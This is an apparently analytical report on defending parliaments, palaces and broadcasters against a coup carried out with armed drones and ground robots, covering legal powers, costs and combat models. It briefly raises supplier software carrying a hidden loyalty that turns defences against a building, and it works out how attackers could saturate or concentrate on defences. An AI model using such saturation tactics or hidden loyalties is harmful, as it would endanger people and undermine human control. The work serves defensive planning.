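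The guards' own AI defences may fail if only the plotters have the best AI, which is what Forethought fears. The danger is greater if the plotters' company supplied the software for the guards' turrets, because a hidden loyalty could turn them against the building. Forethought recommends sharing advanced systems with several independent parties and buying military AI from more than one supplier. For a palace guard, that would mean having at least some defences that contain no software.

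So the objection depends mostly on whether one group can get far ahead of everyone else in AI and use that lead to build thousands of working machines before anyone notices. If it can, present loss rates and hit rates are almost no help in predicting the outcome. If rivals and governments stay within a few months of it, the plotters will probably have improved versions of the machines used in Ukraine, and guards will have improved versions of the same defences. The outcome also depends on what the plotters need the machines to do. Holding a broadcasting station, for example, would still take machines large enough for guards to see and shoot.

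## Who has these defences, and may they use them?

By late 2026, a small number of American police officers had jammers, drone detectors and the legal power to use them. Guards at parliaments and broadcasters, which plotters try to seize first, were usually worse off. Having the equipment may not be enough in a coup, because a plotter inside the government might control it.

### Stadiums, palaces and parliaments

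The largest recent test of police defences against drones was the 2026 football World Cup, with 78 matches in 11 American cities. The FBI detected almost 1,600 drones around the venues and seized more than 700, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026). That is about four detections per city per day over 39 days. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* reports that most of the pilots seem to have been hobbyists taking pictures.

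Kansas City police used federal money to buy detection sensors and hand-held jammers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026). Other World Cup venues had an interceptor that catches a drone in a net and tows it away, and a system that takes over a drone's control link and lands it. Officials had about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do. Ground teams also pursued drones and their pilots, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). The published totals don't separate drones that equipment brought down from drones that officers took from their owners. They are weak evidence about an attack in which 50 armed drones reach one building within minutes.

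There is even less public evidence about heads of state. The Secret Service, which guards the US president, keeps most details of its equipment secret. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, one of two departments that have had legal power to stop drones since 2018. In June 2026 prosecutors charged five men with plotting to fly explosive drones over a martial arts event at the White House. Police first heard of the plot from an alleged conspirator's parents, who were worried about his weapons purchases and online activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Belfair, Washington man arrested*. The suspects were apparently still looking for the drones, according to Iron Mountain Daily News' *Possible White House attack thwarted* (2026), so the plot did not test the defences.

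The US Capitol Police, who guard Congress, lack explicit authority to intercept a drone over their own grounds. A House committee unanimously approved a bill to change this on 24 June 2026, according to *Rep. Crane’s Bill Expanding Capitol Police Drone Authority Advances Through Committee* (Office of Rep. Eli Crane, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB3334* (2025) lists that vote as the bill's latest step.

Britain has recently concentrated on military bases, where staff reported 266 drone incidents in 2025, up from 126 the year before. The government budgeted over £200 million for counter-drone equipment in one year, according to the UK Government's *New powers for Defence personnel to defeat drones*. Ukraine is further ahead, out of necessity. Its Presidential Brigade has tested drones that carry shotguns, and volunteer units outside the regular army learn to fly interceptors.

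### Why bringing down a drone can be a crime

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down may be the same crime as destroying an aeroplane. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes the other federal laws that have limited the police.

| What the defender does | Federal laws it may break |
|---|---|
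| Intercepts the control link to find the drone or its pilot | Wiretapping and surveillance laws |
| Jams or spoofs the drone | Laws against interfering with communications and satellites |
| Takes over the control link | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Shoots, rams or seizes the drone | Laws against destroying or seizing aircraft |

A fixed net probably breaks none of these laws, because the drone flies into it. South Carolina's prisons were using nets while state attorneys general were still asking for the power to disable drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *CNN reports on increasing number of drone deliveries to US prisons*.

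Private jamming is illegal in the United States and Britain. The American ban, section 333 of the Communications Act, covers deliberate interference with any licensed station. In Britain, only the police and certain other agencies may interfere with a drone to prevent crime. The Armed Forces Bill would let authorised defence staff do so at military sites without police help. The bill was still in the House of Lords on 21 October 2026, according to Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*.

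Until December 2025, no state or local police officer in the United States could legally bring down a drone. According to CSIS, venues had asked federal agencies for help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. Congress then passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) quotes section 8602, which lets trained state and local police and prison staff stop a drone that poses a "credible threat". It covers people, facilities, large public gatherings, critical infrastructure and prisons, a list broad enough to include a ministry or a television station.

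The powers may be temporary. A separate Senate version of the bill, the U.S. Congress' *SAFER SKIES Act* (2025), would have ended them on 31 December 2031 and fined agencies up to $100,000 for knowingly acting without the required federal coordination.

Jamming has a weaker legal basis than the other methods. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, argues that Congress chose not to exempt local police from section 333. On 2 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio, ruled that police and prison staff acting under the new law would not be liable, according to its *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. It also gave them permission to transmit for 180 days, which runs out around the end of December 2026 unless the FCC renews it. In August CTIA asked the FCC to reconsider, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's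 *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

### Certificates and signed plans

Officers can qualify to detect drones by taking an online course, but they need two weeks of training at an FBI centre in Alabama before they may jam or destroy one. The centre had trained 61 state and local officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so roughly one in 400 had anyone with this training. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness, so the six buildings in the reference case would need about 30 trained officers to keep one on duty at each.

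The numbers have probably grown since July, but 29 state governors asked the federal government on 6 October for more places at the centre and for regional courses. They also asked for special training for prison staff and more access for the National Guard, the part-time military force that each state maintains (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*).

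A designated official must also sign a plan for each operation, and the agency must notify the FBI's centre before any operation that might bring down a drone. Nobody can do this in the 72 seconds an FPV drone takes to fly 2 km. Prisons and critical infrastructure sites can get a standing plan lasting up to a year, and a government building would need one too. Officers must tell the aviation authority within five minutes of switching on equipment that can disable drones, but this doesn't have to delay them.

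A guard who saw an explosive drone coming would probably shoot anyway and could plead self-defence later. The law matters more in the years before an attack, because a police force that may not use a jammer has little reason to buy one or train anybody to operate it. The new powers cover officers and employees of police and prison agencies but exclude contractors, so a television station's private guards would have to wait for the police.

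The American law also leaves out ground robots, because it covers only uncrewed aircraft. Officers don't need an aviation exemption to shoot a ground robot, but the FCC's ruling doesn't clearly permit them to jam one. Britain's Armed Forces Bill covers machines on land and water as well as in the air, though only for defence sites.

### What civilians can own

In most American states, an adult with no criminal record can buy a shotgun from a dealer after a background check, often on the same day. In Britain a buyer first needs a certificate from the police. The ordinary shotgun certificate covers repeating guns only if they hold no more than three cartridges, so the eight-shot guns that would suit guards on a palace roof require a stricter certificate. South Korean hunters must normally keep their guns at a police station and collect them for the hunting season.

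During a coup, an American hunter could bring a gun from home. A South Korean hunter would need the police to hand one over, and in Seoul in December 2024 the police were blocking the gates of parliament. Having access to a gun doesn't make it wise for a hunter to go to a besieged building uninvited.

Civilians in all three countries can buy camera drones, although they may have to register them or pass a test, and the authorities restrict flights over government buildings. Arming a drone is illegal in all three. An unarmed one could still show guards where robots were unloading, unless the guards' own jammers brought it down. Anyone can buy netting without a licence, which makes it the easiest of these defences for a broadcaster or the owner of a private building to get.

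### When the plotter controls the equipment

In Niger the presidential guard carried out the coup, and in South Korea the president ordered soldiers into parliament. Giving the president's guards better equipment in either country would have strengthened the side staging the coup.

The American system gives the executive branch most of the control over drone defences. The FBI commanded the World Cup's drone defences in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and parts of the Department of Homeland Security did so in the other eight cities. Both answer to the president. The FBI's centre also keeps the list of certified officers. If the plotters included a president or a senior minister, they could order the centre to remove officers from the list. The officers' jammers would still work, but many officers would hesitate to use them without certification.

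Plotters could also disable the equipment. They might lock the cartridges in an armoury, cut the radar feed that interceptor crews depend on, or withhold the updates that a takeover system needs to recognise new drones. Operators of detection systems often list friendly drones so that they don't trigger an alarm. A plotter with access to that list could add the attack drones.

Plotters could get ground robots close by making them look official, for example by painting them in police colours. Police already send robot dogs into sieges, as they did in Massachusetts. Guards could agree beforehand that no robot may enter during an alarm unless someone they know confirms it over a wired line. They might sometimes shoot a real police robot by mistake, but that would destroy equipment rather than kill someone. They can therefore be much quicker to fire at an unconfirmed robot than at a police officer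 whose arrival no one has confirmed.

If every agency buys the same system from one supplier, a single hidden flaw could disable every agency's defences. During the World Cup, a hacker group linked to Iran claimed to have broken into the FBI's counter-drone feeds. A cybersecurity company found that the group's evidence was old marketing footage, so the case shows only that hackers saw the system as a target worth naming. Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk, but the Department of Homeland Security warned before the tournament that separate systems could interfere with each other and leave gaps.

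### Separate keys

Governments could give each branch its own equipment and the authority to use it. The U.S. Congress' *USCP Empowerment Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Capitol Police Board the power to act against drones. The security chiefs of the two chambers sit on this board, so Congress would not have to ask the president's departments for help. Another bill would let state governors use the National Guard against drones, according to the Office of Rep. Michael McCaul's *McCaul, Colleagues Introduce Guard the Skies Act* (2026). The sponsors of both bills had terrorists, criminals and foreign enemies in mind, but the bills would also make it harder for one plotter to disable all the defences. The second bill offers less protection against a plot led by the president, who can take command of the National Guard.

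The benefit of separate custody depends on whether the custodians can act alone. Suppose three officials hold keys to the same defences, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being loyal and reachable on the day. If any one of them can switch the defences on, there is a 99 per cent chance that the defences will be available. If all three must agree, the chance falls to 51 per cent.

Letting any one of the three act alone also makes misuse more likely. If each has a 5 per cent chance of abusing the equipment, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent. These figures hold only if the three are independent, which they would not be if one minister had appointed them all or one company had supplied their software.

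How much approval guards should need before using a defence depends on the harm it can do. They should be able to close shutters and doors without asking anyone, and probably to use shotguns too. A jammer strong enough to block a district's phones might justify requiring a second person's approval, even if that sometimes means guards can't use it when they need it.

Separate custody has other drawbacks. Parliament's guards would need their own trained operators, who would get less practice than a national team. The guards would also become another armed force in the capital, with commanders who might join a coup.

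Training more people in advance makes it harder for plotters to remove everyone who knows how to use the equipment, but it also teaches more people where the defences are weak. Some of this knowledge is already public. A Texas police captain told a Senate hearing that his state's 12 sensors along the Mexican border detected only drones made by DJI and covered 14 per cent of the border.

### The same equipment on the other side

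A drug cartel may have jammed a Texas police drone near Laredo on 22 April 2025. Police were using the small drone to watch two men across the river whom they suspected of working for a cartel. It stopped obeying its controls about 450 m from the men and crashed beside a playground. In *Statement for the Record*, Wilson (2025) blames a cartel. Jamming is plausible, since a Border Patrol drone had failed near the same park the day before. But Mexican soldiers who were expected to bring counter-drone equipment had reached the area a minute before the Texas drone failed. They reportedly had no chance to use it. If so, a cartel is more likely to be responsible, but the case shows how hard it can be to tell who is jamming.

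Wilson also includes reports of cartel members filming themselves with a signal jammer and a Chinese-made drone detector. A government can't keep such equipment from criminals just by refusing it to its own guards. Still, a stolen police jammer would give plotters a working system, and a guard who changed sides would give them somebody who knows how to use it.

| Equipment | What plotters, rebels or criminals could do with it |
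|---|---|
| Jammer | Silence phones, police radios and loyalists' drones |
| Takeover system | Bring down police or news drones |
| Shotgun | Shoot guards and civilians |
| Interceptor drone | Ram police drones, or carry explosives against people |
| Nets, shutters and solid doors | Shelter whoever holds the building |

A government could misuse these powers without any theft. The American rules forbid officers from using counter-drone powers "solely" to disrupt people exercising rights such as free speech and protest, so an official who wanted to stop people from filming soldiers in a square could claim that their drones also endangered the crowd.

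Nets and shutters are the hardest of these defences to turn into weapons, but they can still help plotters. If plotters take the palace before loyal troops arrive, its nets will protect them from the loyalists' drones.

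## How cheaply could a small robotic force be stopped?

Cartridges, nets and shutters that stop drones cost little. The main expense is paying guards to be ready every day for an attack that may come once or never. During an attack, money matters less than the number of drones the guards can deal with at once.

### What each side pays

An FPV drone costs about $400 to $500. Chiu (2026) gives the lower figure in *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, and Azhnyuk used the higher one in Latent Space. Small Wars Journal prices the kind of armed ground robot that held a Ukrainian crossroads for 45 days at $10,000 to $30,000.

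Reports differ more on the price of interceptor drones, partly because they describe different models. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) gives the lowest price. *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (DroneXL, 2026) gives $2,000 to $2,500 for the Sting, a widely used model. *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (C4ISRNET, 2026) gives $3,000 to $5,000 for interceptors in general.

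| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | $400–500 | Reported, 2026 |
| Shahed winged drone | $35,000 | Reported, March 2026 |
| Armed ground robot | $10,000–30,000 | Reported, May 2026 |
| Interceptor drone | $1,000–5,000 | Reported, March 2026 |
| Patriot air defence missile | Over $3 million | Reported, March 2026 |
| Semi-automatic shotgun | $2,000 | Assumed |
| Cartridge, ordinary or tungsten | $1 or $15 | Assumed |
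| Jammer for one building | $50,000 | Assumed |
| Nets, grilles and shutters for one building | $400,000 | Assumed |

The calculations that follow assume round-number prices. The price of nets and shutters is based on Britain's anti-drone spending on prisons, which would average roughly £300,000 per prison if it covered all those in the programme. Protecting a palace might cost more.

The plotters in the reference case would pay $150,000 for their 300 drones, at $500 each, and $2 million for their 100 ground robots, at $20,000 each. These figures exclude vans, explosives, radios and operators.

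### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one machine, divided by what that machine cost the attacker. A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more. A Patriot missile fired at a Shahed gives a ratio of about 85. Livingstone reports that defenders fired more than 800 Patriots in three days early in the 2026 war with Iran. At $3 million each, those missiles cost more than $2.4 billion. Iran had also launched over 500 ballistic missiles, so many of the Patriots were probably fired at missiles that no interceptor drone could have stopped.

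Misses make every defence more expensive. In Militarnyi's *Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026), the drone maker Artem Veselov divides the full cost of a flight, including crew and transport, by the chance that it succeeds. A Ukrainian commander put that chance at 20 to 40 per cent for FPV drones in late 2024. If one flight in four succeeds, a $500 drone costs $2,000 per success for the drones alone. Veselov builds more expensive drones, so he has a reason to stress this, but the arithmetic is sound.

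C4ISRNET reports two conflicting success rates for interceptors. President Zelensky said that over 60 per cent succeed, but in February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, or one for every 4.2 flights. The lower rate may overstate the cost, because some crews may have found no target and brought the interceptor back. The table still uses the lower rate, prices each interceptor at $2,500, and assumes six tungsten cartridges for each drone that a shotgun brings down.

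| Defence and target | Ratio if every shot works | Ratio with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone against a Shahed | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Interceptor drone against an FPV drone | 5 | 21 |
| Shotgun against an FPV drone | 0.03 | 0.18 |

So the weapon that kept Ukraine's air defence affordable costs more than the drones that plotters are most likely to use. Against ground robots, an FPV drone that succeeds one time in four has a cost ratio of 0.1, compared with 3.9 for a Javelin anti-tank missile, which Defense News priced at $78,000 in 2024.

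The shotgun's cost ratio is misleadingly good because it counts only the $15 cartridge lost in a miss. A guard who misses with a shotgun at 30 m may be killed, whereas one who misses with an interceptor 5 km from a city can often launch another.

### Guarding every day against one night

Suppose the government keeps one shooter on duty day and night at each of 40 anti-drone posts across the six buildings. Five people share each post in shifts, so this takes 200 trained shooters. Each year, every shooter is paid $200 a day for three days of practice and fires 250 ordinary cartridges. Repairing the nets costs a fifth of their original price each year.

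| Item | To set up | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nets, grilles and shutters | $2,400,000 | $480,000 |
| 40 shotguns | $80,000 | – |
| Six jammers | $300,000 | – |
| Practice for 200 shooters | – | $170,000 |
| Total | $2,780,000 | $650,000 |

Over ten years this comes to about $9.3 million, or roughly four times what the plotters spent on their machines. Almost any government could afford that, but the estimate holds only if the shooters already work as guards and can watch the sky as part of their job. If a person watching for drones can do little else, the government has to hire 200 more people. At $50,000 a year each, they would cost $100 million over the decade, more than ten times as much as everything else combined, and the price of a cartridge would hardly affect the total.

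According to the blog Naval Gazing, a missile launcher can be cheaper than a laser when attacks are rare, even though a laser costs pennies per shot. If the laser itself costs $1 million and an attack comes once a year, a $100,000 launcher firing one $10,000 missile a year is cheaper, at $200,000 over ten years. In the comments, the blogger adds that the launcher still looks competitive with 40 missiles on standby for a mass attack, at a total of $500,000, provided it could fire them fast enough. The laser makes more sense at the front, where a unit may face a dozen drones a day.

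### Layers that each stop a share

The simplest model of a defence treats it as a series of layers, each of which stops a fixed share of whatever reaches it. Assume that jamming stops 50 per cent of the drones, gunfire 30 per cent of the rest, and nets and shutters 40 per cent of those still flying. The number that gets through is

300 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 63

If jamming fails completely, 126 get through. These shares are illustrative because no test has measured all three defences around one building. CEPA's *Ukraine's Air Defenses* reports that 8 per cent of Russian drones reached their targets in March 2026, and almost 19 per cent in some months of the previous autumn. The model's 21 per cent is slightly worse than the autumn figure, which seems reasonable for guards who get a minute's warning instead of hours.

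More layers help, but each one removes fewer drones than the last. If each layer stops half the drones that reach it, it would take nine layers to bring the expected number getting through below one.

The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose half of the plotters' 300 drones are controlled by radio and half by cable. The guards have a jammer that stops half of all the drones, and they buy a takeover system that also stops half. If the two systems worked independently, 75 drones would get through. But both stop the same 150 radio-controlled drones, so the other 150 get through and the second system adds nothing. A power cut could also disable the jammer, the radar and the floodlights together.

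The drones can share a weakness too. If all 300 use the same radio, a jammer may stop all of them or none. If both outcomes are equally likely, jamming still stops half on average, but the guards will face either no drones or 126 that get past the other two layers, not the 63 in the calculation. Michael Armstrong compared a mathematical model of missile combat with simulations in 486 scenarios and found that the model became less accurate when missiles' results were linked in this way.

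Plotters can also pay to defeat a layer of the defence. Adding a $150 terminal guidance module to each of the 300 drones would cost $45,000. If the modules made jamming useless, 63 more drones would get through. Without the modules, the plotters would have to buy another 300 drones, for $150,000, to get that many more through.

### Posts that each stop a number

A guard with a shotgun does not stop 30 per cent of any number of drones. The guard can shoot a few and then has to reload. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, built a model for a similar problem at sea, where warships fire missiles at each other in salvos, meaning many at once. His basic equation in Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, amounts to

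ships disabled = (missiles arriving − missiles shot down) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

If each of the 40 posts can stop five drones in one attack, and every post can reach every drone, together they can stop 200.

| Drones arriving together | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 250 | 200 | 50 |
| 300 | 200 | 100 |

Doubling the attack from 150 drones to 300 raises the number of hits from zero to 100, because the posts can stop at most 200 drones. Up to that limit, each extra drone only uses up a spare shot, but every drone beyond it gets through. In a real attack, some guards would miss and others would shoot at the same drone, so the change would be more gradual.

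More elaborate simulations also produce thresholds. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulates 50 attacking drones against between one and 70 defending drones to look for a "critical defender count", the smallest number at which the chance of losing the protected site falls almost to zero. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds a threshold in range. If the defenders' weapons reach less than a certain distance, the attacking swarm becomes as dangerous as one 10 to 100 times larger. This suggests that relying on shotguns, which reach only about 50 m, could be risky, although the simulated defenders are drones and the critical distance depends on how the attackers move.

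The assumption that each post could stop five drones is also generous. Azhnyuk heard from Ukrainian pilots about a Russian soldier, whom he compares to Rambo, who shot down about seven FPV drones before one got him. He thinks an average person with a shotgun would usually die. If each post could stop only two drones, the 40 posts would stop 80, and 70 would get through even in an attack by 150.

The number of drones the guards can stop also depends on timing. Two waves of 150 drones would both fail if the guards had time to reload in between. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut Ukrainian gun crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A shooter who needs 12 seconds per drone could stop five in a minute but none in six seconds.

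Decoys carry no explosive but still use up the defenders' capacity. C4ISRNET reports that foam and plywood decoys make up about a third of Russia's mass drone attacks. If the guards could not tell decoys from armed drones, 200 decoys arriving first would exhaust all 40 posts.

### Everything against one building

The 40 posts cannot all reach every drone, because they stand on six buildings. An even split gives each building six or seven posts, which can stop about 33 drones. If the plotters send 50 drones to each building, about 17 get through at each, or 100 in total, as before. If they send all 300 to the president's residence, 267 get through. The attack by 150 drones, which failed completely in the first version of the model, gets 117 through if all of them go to the residence.

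*Effective attacks in the salvo combat model* (2007) examines this choice for naval missiles, where an attacker with a given salvo must decide how many targets to fire at. Suppose ten drones must get past the posts to blast through a building's shutters and doors and reach the people inside. The plotters then need about 43 drones per building, including 33 to exhaust the posts' defences. With 150 drones they should attack three buildings, and with 300 they can attack all six.

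A real defence has some layers that stop a share and others that stop a number. If jamming stops half, the posts then stop up to 33 at each building, and nets and shutters stop 40 per cent of the rest, the results are:

| Drones that get through | Jamming works | Jamming fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sent to each building | 0 | 60 |
| 300 sent to one building | 70 | 160 |

When the plotters spread their drones out, jamming stops only half of them, but that leaves few enough at each building for the posts to stop the rest. Without jamming, 60 drones get through. When the plotters concentrate their drones, no combination of these layers is enough.

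The plotters gain from concentrating their drones only if they know where to strike. If the president could be in any of the six buildings, they have to divide the drones or gamble on one building. Secretly moving the president through a tunnel or in an ordinary car might therefore be a better defence than doubling the number of posts.

### Cheap mass on a single night

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses Hughes's model together with an older one by Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who studied combat during the First World War. Lanchester considered two sides shooting at each other continuously, each losing people at a rate that depends on how many enemies are still firing. Under these conditions a side's strength is

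effectiveness of each fighter × (number of fighters)²

A force twice as large is therefore four times as strong, because it does more damage and spreads the damage it takes over more people. Jeffrey Cares explained in *Punching Combat's Equations* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991) that salvos work differently, because each is a separate pulse of power, reduced by whatever the defender can stop. Davis argues that drones work like salvos.

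Ground robots with machine guns fit Lanchester's model better. If 100 of them fought 33 guards in the open and each robot was as effective as a guard, the robots would win with about 94 left. Each guard would have to be nine times as effective as a robot to make the fight even. But a staircase limits how many robots can fire at once. If they came up five at a time, the guards would beat all 20 groups with about 24 guards left. Davis notes that concentrating forces stops helping once no more of them fit in the space. Government buildings have many narrow spaces like this. The calculation ignores robots that carry explosives, which could kill the guards and destroy the staircase at the same time.

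Davis mainly argues that cheap drones have made it dangerous to gather forces in one place. An army still has to concentrate to take an objective, but it then has to disperse quickly before drones find and destroy it. He quotes the military researcher Jack Watling, who expects an infantry company to succeed in its attack and then suffer a catastrophic defeat.

The first half of this fits a coup well, because plotters could keep their machines in vans across the city and bring them together only for the attack. The second half depends on the army. Robots around a captured palace would be easy targets for an army with its own drones, but on the first night most of that army may not have chosen a side. The danger Davis describes may therefore come too late, unless at least one loyal unit is ready to attack within hours. The guards also cannot follow his advice to disperse, because they have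 to stay with the building.

His argument about cost also assumes a long campaign. He calculates that one Javelin missile costs as much as more than 130 FPV drones, which would achieve 13 times as much even if only one in ten succeeded. The US Navy has fired SM-3 missiles, at over $15 million each, in a campaign against Houthi drones that cost $20,000 at most. A navy that does this for a year may run short of missiles and money. Over a single night, the guards won't run out of money, but they can run out of loaded guns and time. They would be right to fire a $4 million missile at a $500 drone if nothing else would save the president.

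The guards could lose some of both in a surprise attack. In Hughes's model, the side that lands its salvo first destroys part of the other side's defence before that defence can act. If the first few drones killed the shooters at ten of the 40 posts, the guards' capacity would fall from 200 to 150.

Hughes himself warned against treating such results as forecasts. He cited a study by T. R. Beall showing that a simple model can reproduce past naval battles if it is given facts from the battle, such as who fired, when, and how often they hit. Without that information, no model, however detailed, could have predicted how those battles went. The hit rates were often unexpectedly low.

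### What the money buys

Defence planners have sometimes rejected missile defences because each interceptor cost more than the missile it would stop. Costlow (2022) objects in *A Curious Criterion* that this test assumes, among other things, that the attacker knows and trusts the true cost-exchange ratio. Even if coup plotters look up the price of a drone, they can only guess how many guards have practised shooting one.

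The test is still useful for comparing what each side would pay to expand slightly. One more post staffed around the clock needs five people, who cost $250,000 a year, and stops five more drones. The plotters can buy five more drones for $2,500. A government that matches every extra drone with extra shooters pays 100 times as much as the plotters in the first year, and has to pay again the next year.

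Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* treats air defence as a problem of reliability rather than cost, because a single failure is too many. That is partly true of a palace. One drone may decide the coup if it reaches the president's room, but even ten in empty offices would mostly damage property. Guards can therefore tolerate some drones getting through the windows if there are several solid doors beyond them. Hughes calls a ship's ability to take hits its staying power, and considers it the quality least affected by how a battle unfolds, including by poor tactics. An inner room with thick walls likewise protects people even if the guards fail to shoot at all, and it adds nothing to the wage bill.

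Most governments could afford the posts, which could defeat an attack by a few dozen drones. But the posts would not make a larger attack expensive. If they raise the number of drones needed at each building from ten to 43, the plotters must spend only another $16,500 per building, or about $100,000 for all six. The plotters may have more trouble finding people to move, launch and fly almost 200 more drones without anyone noticing.

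## Would these defences force plotters to recruit more people?

Guards might defeat a small robotic force without destroying most of it. If the machines fail at enough of their tasks, the plotters may have to bring in people to finish the job, and people can talk, refuse or change sides. The argument has four steps:

1. Guards can disable many of the machines.
2. The plotters can't replace them with more machines in time or in secret.
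3. People can do the tasks at which the machines fail.
4. So the plot needs more people, which makes it likelier to leak or split.

Guards can plausibly disable a few dozen machines, but probably not several hundred converging on one building. The claim that plotters can't simply buy more machines is much weaker.

### Replacing machines with machines

Suppose the plotters lose 25 per cent of their ground robots on each mission, the lower end of the recent loss rate near Kupiansk. If they send every robot they have each time and want 100 left after four missions, they must start with

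100 ÷ 0.75⁴ ≈ 316

The force then shrinks from 316 to 237, 178, 133 and finally 100.

Plotters could manage with fewer robots by keeping some in reserve. If they send 100 on each mission and replace the 25 they lose each time, they need only 200 in all.

| Loss rate per mission | Robots needed if all go every time | Robots needed with a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 137 | 130 |
| 25% | 316 | 200 |
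| 50% | 1,600 | 300 |
| 75% | 25,600 | 400 |

A reserve saves little at low loss rates but a great deal at high ones. However, guards have an easier job against 100 robots at a time than against 316, so they may stop a larger share.

At $20,000 each, the extra robots would cost $2 million with a reserve and $4.3 million without one. They might not need extra operators. As RAND points out, an operator survives the loss of a robot, so 100 operators could drive 200 robots one after another. Sending all 316 robots at once would take 316 operators if each robot needs its own.

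The plotters would have to buy their reserve robots long before the coup. In *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (Liuksikov, 2025), Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the Ukrainian strike robot unit NC13, says robots take four to eight months to get from the factory to a combat unit. A private buyer could avoid much of the paperwork behind that delay, but nobody could get a new batch overnight.

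How easily plotters could hide the robots depends on how many the country's army already has. *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* (Melkozerova, 2026) reports that Ukraine's army had received about 15,000 ground robots by the end of 2025, and a corrupt officer might hide 316 among them. In a country whose army has none, 316 armed robots would be hard to explain. The plotters would also have to move them. If a van holds four robots, they need 25 drivers for 100 robots and 79 for 316. With lorries that hold 20 each, they would need only 16 drivers for the 316.

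Losing machines may not by itself force plotters to recruit many people, because plotters who expect heavy losses can buy spares beforehand. Only those who underestimate their losses will run short during the coup.

### How many people a robot needs today

Each extra drone generally needs another operator, as Bidochko says. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls Ukraine's ratio of one operator per drone the exception, because other armies typically use several. Older large drones can need 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance crews.

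An FPV drone team in Ukraine typically has three to six people, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and guards (Macaulay, 2026, *In the era of precise mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot*). Plotters flying from a rented flat might not need guards.

A reporter for Washington Monthly (2026) spent a night with an NC13 team as it sent three explosive ground robots towards a Russian bunker. The team had a commander, three operators and a navigator. They drove the robots for about five hours, until a single Russian drone hit two of them and the explosion destroyed the third. The unit says 75 per cent of its robots reach their targets.

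For the reference case, these ratios give very different totals:

| Control arrangement | For 300 aerial drones | For 100 ground robots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator per machine | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Three people per aerial drone, five per three ground robots | 900 | 167 | 1,067 |
| One operator per five machines | 60 | 20 | 80 |

If each machine needed its own operator, the plotters would need 400 people, about as many as in a battalion. Remote control would let them work out of danger, but the plot would still be large. Skilled pilots are also scarce. Macaulay reports that Ukraine trained more than 5,000 drone operators in 2025 and gave only 437 of them its highest certificate.

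Plotters could use fewer pilots by attacking in waves, with each pilot flying several drones in turn. But 100 pilots could send only 100 drones at a time, and the guards could reload between waves. A shortage of pilots therefore makes it harder to saturate the defences, even if the plotters have plenty of drones.

Plotters would need technicians as well as operators. Every robot unit needs a workshop with mechanics, welders and network engineers, according to the Ukrainian outlet vctr.media. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that units have to modify nearly every model before using it, often by fitting their own cameras and Starlink terminals. A one-night attack needs few repairs, but somebody would still have to make these modifications beforehand.

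### What software has changed

Software has already reduced the number of operators needed for some jobs. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, assigns up to five drones to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. The software flies the drones to targets that may be more than 25 minutes away, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a similar system for cargo drones, with which one battalion doubled its deliveries in a month. Defense One (2025) reported that another program cut the crew for a drone mission from nine people to three and might eventually let ordinary soldiers replace trained pilots.

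Plotters would gain less than an army does from having one pilot handle several drones. One pilot can handle five bombers because most of the work is a long flight that can be automated, and the drones reach their targets one after another. An FPV drone launched 2 km from a palace has hardly any flight to automate, and plotters who wanted to overwhelm the guards would need all five drones to arrive together. Terminal guidance would shorten the pilot's part in each attack, and full autonomy would remove it.

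Ground robots are further behind. Those made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid cross only short stretches without a link to their operator, who then takes over again. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, told the outlet Oboronka that automating drone launches from ground robots increases the number of people needed.

### What the Ukrainian forecasts count

According to the Lowy Institute, General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, forecast that ground robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by up to 30 per cent by the end of 2026, and later by up to 80 per cent. Accounts of the claim vary. In Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*, his adviser described a plan to replace about 30 per cent of the corps' infantry. Zinkevych told Melkozerova that the goal was up to 30 per cent of personnel in the most difficult areas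 of the front.

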